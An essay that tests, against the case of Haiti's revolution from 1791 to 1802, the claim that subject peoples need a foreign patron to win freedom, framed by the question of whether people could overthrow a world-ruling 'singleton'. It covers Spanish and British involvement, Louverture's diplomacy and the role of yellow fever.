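# Liberation struggles that succeeded without a foreign patron: Haiti, Ireland and India

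## The claim that a subject people needs an outside ally

Subject peoples who threw off foreign rule often had help from another state. Communist and Arab governments sent arms and money to the Algerians who fought France between 1954 and 1962. The Vietnamese who fought France and then the United States received weapons, training and refuge from abroad. Military writers have concluded from such cases that a subject people cannot free itself without an outside ally. Haiti (independent in 1804), Ireland (1921) and India (1947) are the most obvious exceptions, because no foreign government was clearly responsible for their success.

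Record (2006), who taught strategy at the US Air War College, argued in *The American Way of War* that outside assistance is the most common feature of successful insurgencies and that few if any have won without it. Reider (2014), in *External Support to Insurgencies*, surveyed fifty years of writing on the question and found that most scholars agreed with Record. One of them, John Nagl, called external support "almost always a prerequisite" for success. Others disagreed, including Chalmers Johnson, who pointed out in 1962 that the guerrillas who won in China and Cuba had no secure refuge or unassailable source of supply. But a year later James Cross argued that guerrillas have little chance against a reasonably competent government without large and sustained support across a shared border.

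The claim also matters to writers on advanced AI, who discuss the possibility of a *singleton*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy. An outside ally needs a territory and an army that the ruler does not control. If subject peoples free themselves only with such an ally, people living under a singleton might never get free, because there would be no outside world to help them.

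### Patrons, rivals and two versions of the claim

Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly writers define "support". Reider counts any help from beyond the conflict's borders, from an emigrant's cheque to an expeditionary force. A claim about support in that sense is hard to refute and not very informative.

A *foreign patron* is, more narrowly, a state that deliberately gives a revolt arms, money, troops, bases or diplomatic backing over a sustained period. *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (Byman, Chalk and colleagues, 2001) reports that such states commonly provide arms, money and a safe place to train. Some plead the rebels' cause with the major powers. Patrons rarely send their own armies, but when they do, it often makes a large difference.

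*Outside leverage*, the wider term, means any pressure on the ruler from beyond its territory that helps the revolt, whether or not anyone intends to help. All patrons supply it, but much of it comes from other sources. Of the 74 insurgencies active since 1991 that Byman and colleagues surveyed, 44 had significant help from a state and 19 from a diaspora, meaning emigrants and their descendants living abroad. Diasporas mostly send money, and they are steadier donors than governments and less inclined to want control in return. A movement that depends on their donations has outside leverage but no patron. The same is true of rebels who cross a border that the neighbouring state is too weak to police, which Reider classes as passive support.

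The *metropole* is the ruling country of an empire, as distinct from its colonies. A *rival power* is a state strong enough to threaten the metropole and so tie down its forces or money. It may be hostile to the rebels or unaware of them.

The strong version of the claim is that a revolt needs a patron to succeed, while the weak version is only that the ruler must have rivals, whether or not they intend to help.

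A foreign power can help a revolt succeed without supporting it. Suppose a kingdom keeps 10,000 soldiers in an island colony and needs at least 5,000 to hold it. The islanders revolt. In the same month, a neighbouring empire that wants the kingdom's border provinces masses an army on the frontier, and the king recalls 7,000 men from the island. The islanders defeat the 3,000 who remain. The empire sent the islanders nothing, and it closes its ports to their ships because it has colonies of its own and dislikes the example the revolt sets.

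The islanders won without a patron, so a subject people does not always need an outside ally. Their victory is still consistent with the weaker claim that the ruler must have an outside enemy, because a rival's army drew the king's troops off the island. Refuting that claim would take a case in which the king of another island was at peace, secure on every border, and kept all 10,000 men in place, but still lost.

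Showing that Haiti or Ireland had no patron isn't enough to show that people could overthrow a singleton. A singleton would have no rivals, and its subjects would have no outside patron. If the weak version of the claim is true, refuting the strong version gives no reason to think they could succeed.

A softer form of the weak version has scholarly support. Andreas Wimmer, in *The global rise of the nation-state* (2012), argued that nationalists tended to prevail when the imperial centre had little global economic and military power or when wars had weakened it. He also gave weight to other factors, such as how long nationalists had been mobilising the population and whether neighbouring peoples already had their own states. Tesser (2024), in *Rethinking the End of Empire*, is more sceptical about the effect of war, because empires remained workable forms of rule even after major wars had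 weakened them. Tesser puts more weight on what the great powers did, and notes that they had long aided rebels in their competitors' territories. If that was the usual pattern, patrons and rivals usually appeared together, as one would expect when a government's best reason to arm another country's rebels is to hurt that country. Only cases with a rival and no patron can then distinguish between the two versions.

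### How to test it

Both versions are claims about a *necessary condition*, something without which an outcome cannot occur. In principle, one clear success without the condition is enough to refute such a claim, however many other successes had it.

People who make the claim usually hedge it. Record wrote "few if any", and Nagl wrote "almost always". If Haiti, for example, is a clean case of victory without a patron, it disproves the claim that successful revolts must have one, but leaves open whether they almost always do. The difference matters considerably for a singleton, because "must" would rule out successful revolt altogether, while "almost always" would leave a small chance of it over a long enough time.

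It is harder to decide what a factor contributed when it was present. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that an analyst who cannot run experiments has only two ways to check whether one thing caused another. The analyst can find other real cases that are alike in the relevant respects, except that some lacked the supposed cause, or imagine the case itself without the cause and ask what would have happened.

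Comparing three revolts is not enough to establish why they succeeded. Fearon calculates degrees of freedom as the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory factors, minus one. With three cases and four candidate factors (a rival's war, disease among the troops, an empty treasury and the rebels' own strength), the result is 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, and below zero no causal conclusion is legitimate. Fearon also warns against the common habit of listing several causes that were present in every success. Perhaps only one of them mattered, and we couldn't tell which from the list.

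That leaves the *counterfactual test*, which is to judge whether the revolt would probably still have succeeded if one factor were removed and the rest left as they were. Anyone who uses it has to spell out the imagined alternative. Fearon's example is Alfred Stepan's account of the Brazilian coup of 1964, which Stepan blamed partly on President Goulart's choices. Fearon objected that Stepan had not said enough about what would have followed from different choices. If no civilian could have governed Brazil by then, Goulart's choices mattered less than they seemed to. Similarly, anyone who imagines a colonial revolt without a war that affected it has to say how many more soldiers the metropole would have sent, and whether its treasury could have paid them.

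The test gives wrong answers when several causes, each sufficient alone, act together. In the island example, imagine that a fever also kills seven in ten soldiers. The islanders still win without the empire's army on the frontier, because the fever reduces the garrison from 10,000 men to 3,000, and they still win without the fever, because the king recalls 7,000 men. Someone who removes one factor at a time will conclude that neither made any difference, but if both are removed, the garrison stays at full strength and the revolt fails. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The remedy is to remove the factors together as well as singly, though the answer is then less certain because the imagined world is further from the real one.

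It also affects the weak version directly. The king did have a rival in the case of the fever-ridden island, so the case is not a clear counterexample. But if the fever alone would have destroyed the garrison, the revolt did not need the rival, and the case still counts against the weak version. How strongly it counts depends on how sure we are that the fever would have been enough. Such a refutation is weaker than one from a revolt that succeeded when the ruler had no apparent rival, but a historian may have to settle for it.

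The test can also count too many things as causes. Pascal's remark about Cleopatra is the standard illustration. With a shorter nose she might not have captivated Antony, and the history of the world might have been different, but it would be odd to list her nose among the causes of the First World War. One answer Fearon considers is that a real cause must make the outcome noticeably more likely than the countless other things that might have happened. A rival's army on the border meets that standard, while a governor's cold on the morning of a battle usually doesn't.

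### What counts as success

Testing this claim requires some agreement on which revolts succeeded, and independence comes in degrees. In 1921 Ireland obtained the status of a dominion, a self-governing country within the British Empire under the Crown. Independence also came with partition in both Ireland and India, and Haiti later agreed to pay France for recognition. Byman and colleagues counted a movement as successful if it took over the government or gained a substantial degree of autonomy.

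A colonial revolt can reasonably be said to succeed if the metropole loses the power to govern most of the territory and does not get it back. Haiti, Ireland and India all meet this standard. The terms a revolt wins show how complete its success was, and one that won poor terms may have lacked the leverage to get better ones. The standard does not require victory on the battlefield, and neither does *How Do Rebellions Succeed or Fail?*, which lists as requirements a weakened state, a population at least partly sympathetic or neutral, money and materials, and a movement that people could accept as a government.

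Some scholars would also require recognition by other states. Coggins (2011), in *Friends in High Places*, argued that international politics decides which would-be states become states, because membership depends on acceptance by the existing members. That may well be right about membership. But using recognition to test whether a revolt succeeded would settle the argument by definition, because only outsiders can grant it and so no people could ever free itself alone. If a single power ruled the whole world, no other state would be left to grant recognition, and a revolt could not succeed whatever happened on the ground. It is better to ask who governs the territory and treat recognition as a separate matter.

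### Why failed revolts belong in the comparison

A long list of successful revolts with patrons is weak evidence that patrons help unless failed revolts had them less often. John Stuart Mill used the weather to illustrate this kind of reasoning. Westerly winds blow in England about twice as often as easterly ones, so if it rains twice as often with a west wind, there is no sign that the wind's direction affects the rain. Likewise, if nine in ten successful revolts had patrons and nine in ten failed ones did too, patrons would make no visible difference to the outcome.

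Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, examines a dispute of this kind. Theda Skocpol had studied countries that had great social revolutions and argued that foreign threats helped bring those revolutions about. Barbara Geddes tested the idea on Latin America, where seven serious defeats in war led to no revolution, and two revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, came without a defeat in the previous twenty years. Geddes took this as evidence against Skocpol, since defeat was neither sufficient nor necessary for revolution. Sekhon then compared the rates and found that revolution followed one defeat in eight, against about one in eighteen of the twenty-year periods without a defeat. A factor that isn't necessary for an outcome can still make it more likely. Sekhon adds that even this comparison may mislead, because weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and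 to collapse from within.

Failed revolts can't refute the claim that an outside ally is necessary, but they do show when other factors are not enough on their own. Reider's examples include the Huk rebellion in the Philippines, the communist insurgency in Malaya and the Mau Mau rising in Kenya, all cut off from material help abroad and all defeated. These defeats fit the strong version of the claim, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because the Mau Mau, for one, drew on a single people in one region and might have lost even with a patron. Malaya and Kenya also show that a distracted ruler is not enough for a revolt to succeed. Britain beat both revolts during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was a formidable rival, just as it put down the Indian rising of 1942 in the middle of a world war.

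Statistical studies of insurgencies have not settled whether rebels need an outside ally. In *Third-Party Insurgencies*, Lawrence reports on 89 cases (the published table has 83) studied at the Dupuy Institute, a military-history research group, including almost all the insurgencies since the Second World War. He found no correlation between the level of outside support and the outcome, and concluded that such support was not a primary driver of success. Rebels won 7 of the 23 conflicts in which the revolt was primarily indigenous, 18 of the 44 with some outside support and 5 of the 14 with considerable support. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, also covers 89 cases but suggests that sponsorship matters. Insurgents with a state sponsor won two decided cases for every one they lost, while those whose sponsor withdrew entirely won one for every four they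 lost. Connable and Libicki warn that these correlations do not necessarily show causes, and a sponsor may well desert a revolt because it is already losing. Lyall and Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines*, which covers a longer period, finds that states routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less in the twentieth, which makes Haiti's victory in 1804 more surprising than India's in 1947. Lawrence's seven victories by primarily indigenous revolts are probably the strongest evidence here against the strong version of the claim, although "primarily indigenous" leaves room for a little foreign help, and only the history of each revolt can show how much there was.

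## Saint-Domingue, 1791 to 1801: a slave revolt among warring empires

Before independence, Haiti was the French colony of Saint-Domingue, on the western part of the Caribbean island of Hispaniola. Spain had ceded it to France in 1697 but still held the rest of the island, Santo Domingo. By 1791 Saint-Domingue was probably the richest colony in the world. According to History Today's *The British Army and the Slave Revolt*, it grew about two-fifths of the world's sugar and more than half of its coffee, and produced roughly twice as much overall as the whole British West Indies.

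The colony relied on the labour of enslaved people, about 500,000 of whom lived there in 1789, alongside some 30,000 whites and 28,000 free people of colour. Most free people of colour had both African and European ancestors, and some owned plantations and slaves themselves. In *Toussaint Louverture*, a biography of the revolt's best-known leader, Forsdick and Høgsbjerg (2017) report that up to one in three captives died within a year of arriving from Africa, and that by the late 1780s slave traders were bringing in almost 30,000 more each year. Many of the enslaved had therefore grown up in Africa, and some had fought in wars there.

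The plantations grew crops for export and could not feed the people who worked on them. France could not feed them either, so planters bought fish, flour and cattle from the United States. As Nickel showed in *United States' Foreign Policy during the Haitian Revolution* (2001), the colony took about eleven per cent of American exports in 1790, and more than 500 American ships traded there the next year. Any government of the colony needed American ships to supply it, and American merchants wanted access to its ports regardless of who governed.

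### The rising of August 1791

The French Revolution of 1789 divided the colony's free population. Planters wanted more autonomy, royalists and revolutionaries fought for control, and free people of colour demanded the vote. In 1790 a planter of colour, Vincent Ogé, led a small rising for political rights without asking the enslaved to join it, and the authorities broke him on the wheel. The National Assembly in Paris then gave the vote to people of colour whose parents had both been free. This enraged the white planters, and in the south they went to war with the free people of colour.

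The enslaved people of the northern plain rose in late August 1791. Their leaders included slave-drivers and coachmen from about a hundred plantations, who had planned the revolt at meetings over the previous weeks. They meant to seize the main port, Cap Français, while the Colonial Assembly was sitting there, but some groups began too early, which gave the planters time to defend the town. The revolt still grew, from perhaps 2,000 people at the start to about 20,000 by early September and some 80,000 by the end of November, nearly half of the enslaved population of the north.

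No foreign government started the revolt. Madison Smartt Bell, a biographer of Louverture, has revived an old allegation that royalist officials secretly organised it to frighten their revolutionary opponents. Forsdick and Høgsbjerg find the evidence weak, and the plotters would in any case have been French officials, not foreign agents.

Without outside help, the rebels could hold much of the countryside but not win. They failed to break through a line of forts to the west, and by December they were starving on land they had burned. Two of their leaders, Jean-François Papillon and Georges Biassou, offered to send their followers back to the plantations in return for an amnesty for 300 leaders, an end to whipping and one more free day a week. The white assembly of the north refused. The next summer, the leaders demanded freedom for everyone. France sent about 6,000 more soldiers in 1792,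 and by early 1793 they had beaten the rebels repeatedly and driven them into the mountains.

Disease was already killing those French soldiers. Geggus (1979), in *Yellow Fever in the 1790s*, examined records for eight of the French units sent in 1792 and found death rates broadly similar to those that later destroyed the British army in the colony. One of the less affected regiments lost 36 per cent of its men to disease in eleven months. The French were beating the rebels, but their army needed constant replacements.

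### Spanish commissions and a British invasion

In January 1793 the French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI, and France was soon at war with Spain and Britain. Spain, which had loosely supported the rebels, now offered them a formal alliance against France. It promised them guns, supplies, land and other rewards, and freedom for the men who fought. Spain hoped to regain the territory it had lost a century earlier. By June about 10,000 rebels were serving as Spanish auxiliaries. Jean-François and Biassou became lieutenant-generals.

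Toussaint Louverture became a colonel. He was about fifty and had been born into slavery but free since the 1770s. He had worked as a coachman and had briefly owned at least one slave. He had joined the revolt some weeks after it began, as Biassou's secretary and doctor, and had since trained a force of about 600 hand-picked men.

Spain needed the rebels badly because it never had more than about 3,500 troops of its own on the island, and disease kept many of those out of action. But its promise of freedom covered the fighters but not the people on the plantations. Early in 1794, white planters under Spanish protection started using the whip again. Biassou sold the wives and children of some of Louverture's soldiers into slavery, and Louverture's Spanish superior took Biassou's side.

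Britain came as the rebels' enemy, gave them nothing and meant to keep slavery. French planters who hated the Revolution had negotiated with ministers in London for protection, and in September 1793 the first 600 British soldiers landed from Jamaica. The planters welcomed them and handed over the naval fortress at Môle Saint-Nicolas. By the following spring Britain held almost a third of the colony, and in June 1794 it took Port-au-Prince. Britain's war with France nevertheless helped the rebels, because the French government needed its soldiers in Europe and could ship very few across an ocean where the British navy was stronger.

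### Emancipation as a way to get soldiers

Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, the two commissioners who governed for the French Republic, had arrived in September 1792 declaring that the colony could not do without slavery. By the next summer they faced white counter-revolutionaries as well as black troops armed by Spain. On 20 June 1793 they promised freedom and citizenship to black warriors who would fight for the Republic "against Spain or other enemies". Fighting between white factions in Cap Français destroyed much of the port over the same few days. On 29 August Sonthonax abolished slavery in the northern province, though he required the freed people to stay on the plantations and work for pay.

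Sonthonax had opposed slavery as a young lawyer in France. The rebels had already ended it in much of the north, so his decree partly recognised what they had done. But the order of events suggests that he acted when he did because he needed troops. He first offered freedom only to men who would fight. That August many free citizens in the north, some of them white, were also calling for general liberty to rally the slaves to the Republic.

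Three deputies from the colony, one black, one white and one of mixed descent, took the news to Paris. On 4 February 1794 the National Convention abolished slavery throughout the French empire. Many members believed in the principle, and public feeling against the "aristocracy of the skin" was strong. They also saw its military use against Britain, and Georges Danton told them, "Today the Englishman is dead!"

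Louverture joined the French in May 1794, and historians still argue about why. He had rejected the commissioners' first offer, answering that the blacks wanted to serve under a king. At the end of August 1793 a republican officer sent him a copy of Sonthonax's abolition decree, but he stayed with Spain for another eight months. So local emancipation alone did not persuade him to change sides, perhaps because nobody knew whether Paris would uphold it or whether the Republic would survive.

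By the spring, rumours of the Convention's vote were reaching the colony, and on 5 May the French general Étienne Laveaux invited Louverture to change sides. Louverture's quarrel with Biassou had turned violent, and black labourers were rebelling on plantations under Spanish control. He told Laveaux that the Spaniards wanted black people to kill one another so that they could re-enslave the survivors. Principle and calculation are hard to separate here. Commitment to abolition alone would probably have led him to join the French once Paris had confirmed it, but so would a wish to be on the winning side, since abolition gave the Republic a far larger pool of recruits than Spain could hope for.

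Toussaint Louverture brought the French about 4,000 soldiers and a belt of territory across the north. Over the next year and a half, he defeated his former comrades in a series of campaigns, and many of the soldiers Spain had recruited to conquer the colony helped France keep it. Spain made peace with France in 1795, and Jean-François and Biassou left the island under Spanish protection.

Louverture was now a French officer, which makes the decade hard to describe as one long struggle against France. From 1794 until 1802 the former slaves had what most of them had fought for, under the French flag. France gave them legal freedom and military rank, but after recalling the commissioners in 1794, it left Laveaux to face Spain and Britain without help.

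### How Britain lost

Geggus estimated that Britain sent 20,200 soldiers to Saint-Domingue in five years. About 12,700 of them died there and nearly 1,500 went home as invalids. Another thousand or so probably died before they arrived, mostly of typhus in Ireland, and about 2,500 sailors died as well. Encyclopedias sometimes give 100,000 British dead or wounded, about five times the number of soldiers who went. That figure may come from an old estimate that 50,000 soldiers and seamen died in the whole West Indies and another 50,000 were discharged as invalids.

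Disease killed about 95 per cent of the soldiers who died, while battle and all other causes killed only around 600. The main killer was yellow fever, a virus that mosquitoes carry. Anyone who survives an attack is immune for life. Most long-term residents, black and white, had probably had a mild attack in childhood or soon after arriving, but soldiers fresh from Europe had not. The army packed these soldiers into ports, where the mosquitoes bred in water containers. In peacetime the French garrison had lost about 6 per cent of its men a year, and less than 3 per cent by 1786. British units during the occupation usually lost between half and three-quarters. One cavalry regiment, the York Hussars, lost nearly a quarter of its men in ten days in July 1796.

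I think the black armies contributed to the British losses from fever, and some of the British officers involved also thought that fever alone did not explain the defeat. By the end of 1794 Louverture in the north and west, and André Rigaud, a general of colour, in the south, had confined the British to four separate patches of coast, which contained the ports where yellow fever was worst. A quick victory would have let the British move their men to healthier ground in the hills, but the black armies prevented one.

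The timing also suggests that fever doesn't fully explain Britain's failure. Geggus found that deaths fell sharply in 1797, as the surviving soldiers acquired immunity and a new commander introduced reforms. The British army lost about 2.5 per cent of its men that May, compared with more than 20 per cent in October 1795. In June Louverture's troops stormed forts around the port of Saint-Marc, standing on one another's shoulders when their ladders proved too short. They failed to take the town, but Britain was no nearer to conquering the colony than it had been in 1794. It withdrew in 1798, after spending more than £7 million, with only about 2,100 of its soldiers still alive in the colony.

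In 1795 Britain also decided to raise regiments of black soldiers, the West India Regiments. Lockley (2020) traces the decision mainly to doctors' belief that Africans resisted yellow fever, but also to the large numbers of black troops the French had armed in Saint-Domingue. By then Spain, France and Britain all wanted slaves as soldiers, which had not been true in August 1791, and each had offered freedom to black men who would fight for it.

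### Louverture's diplomacy, 1798 to 1801

Thomas Maitland, who took command of the British army in March 1798, had thought for two years that Britain should not be on the island. He negotiated the withdrawal with Louverture, not with the French government's agent, Joseph d'Hédouville. In late August, Maitland and Louverture made a secret agreement. Britain would end its blockade and allow trade, which would give British merchants coffee and sugar. In return, Louverture would not spread the revolt to Jamaica, Britain's largest slave colony. That December, the London Gazette announced that the treaty had recognised the island's independence.

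Louverture never declared independence, but he had forced Hédouville out in October and expected trouble from Paris. He told his adopted nephew, General Moïse, that he did not want to fight France but would defend himself if attacked, and that he could count on "assistance and protection".

Louverture turned to the United States for trade. In 1798 the Americans had begun an undeclared naval war with France because French privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade) were seizing their merchant vessels, and they had suspended trade with French territory. Louverture wrote to President John Adams and promised to protect American ships. In early 1799 Congress allowed the president to reopen trade, and Louverture agreed with the American consul, Edward Stevens, to open his market and end privateering from his ports. American merchants then sold him guns and ammunition.

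The Americans soon gave Louverture naval support as well as trade. Before he left, Hédouville had told Rigaud that he no longer had to obey Louverture, and he advised the French government to set the two men against each other. Rigaud attacked in June 1799. Papers held by the USS Constitution Museum show that the US Navy ordered its captains to stop Rigaud's armed ships and any neutral vessel that might be supplying his army. On 27 February 1800 the warship General Greene bombarded Rigaud's forts at Jacmel, on the south coast, while Louverture's troops attacked by land. Louverture thanked the crew with 10,000 pounds of coffee. Some American officers thought this looked like a bribe, and their commodore, Silas Talbot, told another captain to refuse any such present. Talbot also said it was "of great consequence to the United States" to subdue Rigaud's men because they had preyed on American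 ships and sailors.

Rigaud fled in July 1800, leaving Louverture in control of the whole colony. American help probably shortened the war without deciding it. Louverture started with 13,000 or 14,000 experienced soldiers against Rigaud's 8,000, and France never sent the support Rigaud hoped for.

All this depended on Louverture's promise not to export the revolt. But according to the Stanford Humanities Center's *How Toussaint de Breda Became Opening*, the French Republic instructed him to carry abolition and war abroad and so ruin the British and American economies. In 1799 Isaac Sasportas, a young merchant inspired by the French Revolution, persuaded the new French agent to prepare 4,000 men to invade Jamaica. Sasportas slipped onto the island, where he planned to start a rising by poisoning the governor's coffee on Christmas Day. Louverture warned the British, who hanged Sasportas two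 days before Christmas.

Girard (2009), in *Black Talleyrand*, concluded from this diplomacy that Louverture was more a traditional European statesman than an idealistic slave rebel. The title refers to the French foreign minister, who was famous for his flexibility. Girard later portrayed Louverture as above all a pragmatist and social climber. Forsdick and Høgsbjerg object that an ambitious man had safer ways to get rich than leading former slaves into battle. They do not dispute the betrayal of Sasportas. They compare Louverture with the maroons of Jamaica, communities of escaped slaves who had won treaties from the British in the 1730s and in return helped put down other slaves' revolts.

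I doubt that the Jamaican affair can settle this argument, because both an ambitious ruler and a sincere emancipator who put his own people's freedom first would have kept the peace with Britain. Saint-Domingue needed imported food and gunpowder, and British warships could have cut off both. They could also have sunk the transports carrying 4,000 men to Jamaica. The bargain harmed people elsewhere, because the leaders of the first successful slave revolt in the Caribbean were now helping a slave empire prevent another revolt.

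### Were these powers patrons?

On one reading, the rebels had several patrons in turn. Spain gave them weapons and commissions before the United States became involved. In *Diplomacy in Black and White*, Johnson (2014) treats the American connection as an alliance that brought economic help, munitions and the US Navy's first action on behalf of a foreign ally, and argues that it helped bring Haiti into being. Forsdick and Høgsbjerg instead describe Louverture as playing one imperialist power off against another. On this reading, he took what he could from governments that defended slavery and would have been glad to see it restored.

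The second reading describes the foreign powers' motives better. Spain and Britain wanted the colony, and the Americans wanted its trade. Nickel finds that Washington, Adams and Jefferson all preferred loose French control of the island, and under Washington the United States traded with and aided every side. But a foreign power can be a patron without sharing the rebels' aims, and most patrons don't share them.

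By the definition used here, Haiti's revolt had a foreign patron at times. Spain was one from 1793 to 1795, although after May 1794 it was supporting the losing side of a divided revolt. The United States was somewhat less clearly a patron for about two years, because merchants sold the arms and the navy fought Rigaud, not France. Britain was never a patron. It spent five years trying to conquer the colony, then agreed to stop harming it, which was valuable to the revolt but did not amount to support.

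If Spain had fought France but given the rebels nothing, they would probably still have gained emancipation, though perhaps later and with different leaders. They were losing in early 1793, and without Spanish guns some of their bands might have collapsed. But France would still have been short of soldiers, with Spain on one side and Britain about to land on the other, so the French commissioners would still have had good reason to offer freedom to men who could fight.

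If the European war is removed as well, the rebels' prospects look much worse. The commissioners would have had little reason to give up slavery. Fever would still have killed many of the arriving French troops, as it did in 1792, but a France at peace could have kept replacing them for years. I suspect the rebels would have survived in the mountains, as the Jamaican maroons had, but never governed the colony. This suggests that the war between France and its rivals helped them more than any gift of arms.

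Louverture's position in 1801 still depended on the war between Britain and France. Napoleon Bonaparte, who had taken power in France in 1799, confirmed him as commander-in-chief while Britain controlled the sea. In October 1801 the two countries agreed on preliminary peace terms. Before the end of the year Bonaparte sent a fleet to retake the colony, and neither Britain nor the United States tried to stop it.

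## Haiti, 1802 to 1804: yellow fever, the British navy and the French defeat

Bonaparte could send an army to Saint-Domingue only because Britain had stopped fighting France. In May 1801 he had ordered the navy to prepare 3,600 soldiers at Brest, but they would have had to get past a British blockade. On 7 October, the day after he approved the preliminary peace terms, he raised the force at Brest to 6,000 and ordered another 5,600 men to sail from other ports. He enlarged it again when he heard how big and well trained Louverture's army was. In a study of the expedition's naval side, Girard counts 32 ships of the line (the largest warships of the time) and 22 frigates that reached the colony in the spring of 1802, about two thirds of the French navy.

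No foreign government sided with Louverture against the French expedition. Bonaparte asked for Britain's consent to the expedition before the two countries had signed a final treaty, because the fleet had to leave in the autumn so that the army could fight before the summer fevers. British ministers approved of bringing former slaves back under control, but they expressed "surprise and worry" at the size of the fleet, which could easily have attacked Jamaica instead. Bonaparte refused to disarm his ships, though he assured the British that they were so badly manned that they "must run away from a very small force". Britain let them sail and sent a squadron to match them. President Jefferson promised that American merchants would help supply the French.

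Louverture had provoked Bonaparte in July 1801 by issuing a constitution in which he abolished slavery for ever and made himself governor for life. *El virus mortífero* (Murgueitio Manrique, 2025) describes how the colony's director of fortifications, Charles de Vincent, took a copy to Paris and advised against an invasion. Vincent warned that the climate would kill a newly landed army, and that even a victory would lead to a long guerrilla war in the mountains. Bonaparte went ahead because he wanted Saint-Domingue to be the centre of an American empire that would include Louisiana. He gave the command to his brother-in-law, General Charles Leclerc. Leclerc's secret instructions, which did not mention slavery, were to take the ports and deport all the leading officers of colour.

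### The landings and Louverture's surrender

Louverture watched the main French fleet gather off the eastern end of the island in late January 1802. He had about 20,650 soldiers, but they were scattered across Hispaniola. At Cap Français, the commander, Henri Christophe, removed the channel buoys, and the French admiral had forgotten to bring a pilot who knew the port. Leclerc had to land further along the coast, which gave Christophe time to burn the town. By one count, only 60 of its 800 houses survived.

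The French did better elsewhere. They captured Port-au-Prince and Fort-Liberté before the defenders could set fire to them. In the formerly Spanish part of the island, a French general with 450 men persuaded Louverture's brother Paul to surrender. Other commanders changed sides in return for an amnesty and their old ranks. By early March, Louverture had only about 10,000 men left.

The hardest fighting was at Crête-à-Pierrot, a fort in the interior that about 1,500 rebels held with nine cannon. In the first assaults, 600 French soldiers died. The French took the fort on 24 March after a bombardment, but Jean-Jacques Dessalines, Louverture's second-in-command, escaped. By then, according to Murgueitio Manrique, 4,000 French soldiers were dead and 4,500 wounded men were in hospital.

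Yellow fever did not cause most of the early French losses. Nicolas Pierre Gilbert, an army doctor whose account appears in Saint-Domingue Lost's *Histoire médicale de l'armée française, à Saint-Domingue*, dated the start of the epidemic at Cap to about 20 April, when the victorious troops returned there. Murgueitio Manrique puts the first cases two or three weeks earlier. Montana State University's *The Haitian Debacle* blames yellow fever for the loss of a third of Leclerc's original force by the end of April, but the French had already lost about that many by late March. Other illnesses account for some of the early deaths, since Leclerc reported 1,200 men in hospital within weeks of landing, but the rebels also did a good deal of damage before the fever arrived.

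### Did Louverture plan to wait for the fever?

The best evidence that Louverture expected disease to defeat the French is a letter he wrote to one of his generals in 1802, which the French captured. The environmental historian John McNeill translates it in a lecture, *Mosquito Revolutions* (McNeill, 2013). Louverture wrote that until the rainy season came to "rid us of our enemies", his only weapons were destruction and fire. He had worked in a hospital and served as a doctor to the rebels, and he had seen what disease did to the British in the 1790s. Dessalines also told his followers that the French would do well at first but would soon "fall ill and die like flies".

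Louverture's intention is fairly clear from the letter, but he did not carry it out very well. McNeill groups him with commanders who avoided decisive battle and left the enemy to die of disease. Yet his army fought the French at Ravine-à-Couleuvres in February and defended Crête-à-Pierrot for three weeks in March. Christophe made terms with Leclerc in April. Louverture surrendered around 1 May, just as the epidemic was beginning, and Dessalines soon did the same.

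Bonaparte's timing helps to explain this. McNeill (1999), in *Ecology, Epidemics and Empires*, calculates that the defenders of a Caribbean port usually had to hold out for only three to six weeks before yellow fever destroyed the besiegers. Leclerc landed in the dry season, so Louverture had to wait about eleven weeks for the epidemic, and too many of his generals gave up before then. Louverture may have surrendered so that he could wait at home on his estate while the French fell ill, and Leclerc suspected him of plotting.

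In early June a French general invited Louverture to a meeting, asking for his help to put down some bandits, and arrested him there. Leclerc shipped him to France with his family. Louverture wrote to Bonaparte from the ship, admitting mistakes but pointing out that Leclerc had given his word of honour. He died in a mountain prison in April 1803.

When Louverture was arrested, France seemed to have won. Leclerc had taken control of the colony, which neither Spain nor Britain had managed to do, and Louverture's former generals were disarming the population for the French.

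### Why the fever killed the French and spared most of the rebels

A yellow fever epidemic depends on a chain of infections that breaks easily. A female *Aedes aegypti* mosquito picks up the virus by biting a sick person, whose blood is infectious for only three to six days. She lives for a few weeks and rarely flies more than 300 metres. The virus dies with her unless she bites someone who has never had the disease, because survivors are immune and cannot pass it on.

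The chain of transmission usually broke in a Caribbean town, because most adults had caught yellow fever as children and were immune. A mosquito there was unlikely to infect anyone, so even the few people who were not immune were fairly safe, an effect epidemiologists call herd immunity.

Leclerc's army, like the British army before it, raised the proportion of people who could catch yellow fever by filling the ports with young men from places too cold for the mosquito. Mosquitoes also bred on plantations near the ports, in thousands of clay pots used for draining sugar, which stood empty for most of the year and filled with rain. When the wet season began, almost every soldier a mosquito bit could catch the virus and pass it on. The virus was also most likely to kill young men. McNeill gives death rates in vulnerable populations as high as 85 per cent of those who fell ill.

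Most of the rebels had grown up either in the colony or in parts of Africa where yellow fever was always present. In the mountains, they were also further from the mosquitoes. In 1999 McNeill thought that people of West African descent had almost certainly inherited some resistance as well, but by 2013 he considered this "probably not true". Childhood exposure is enough to explain the rebels' resistance, since whites born in the colony also seldom died of the fever.

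French decisions made the epidemic worse. Leclerc's doctors told him to isolate the sick, drain standing water and station his troops in cool places. They believed bad air caused the disease, but Girard observes that their advice would also have worked against mosquitoes. Leclerc ignored it. He also kept the navy in port when his admiral begged him to send the ships on cruises, apparently so that the sailors would run the same risks as his soldiers. The ship of the line *Aigle* lost about a man a day and went home with half its crew.

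But Leclerc could not easily have moved everyone to the hills, because he needed the ports for food and reinforcements, and the rebels were strongest in the mountains. The burning of Cap had also damaged its hospital, and patients now lay on straw and crushed sugar cane in a large shed.

Reinforcements kept the epidemic going because they arrived in small groups, and each group gave the virus new people to infect. Denis Decrès, the navy minister, had found warships too expensive for moving troops and switched to merchant vessels, which carried fewer men at a time. A brigade of Polish soldiers left Italy in May 1802 and arrived in September, in the middle of the epidemic. A year later only 20 of the 984 men in its first battalion were still alive.

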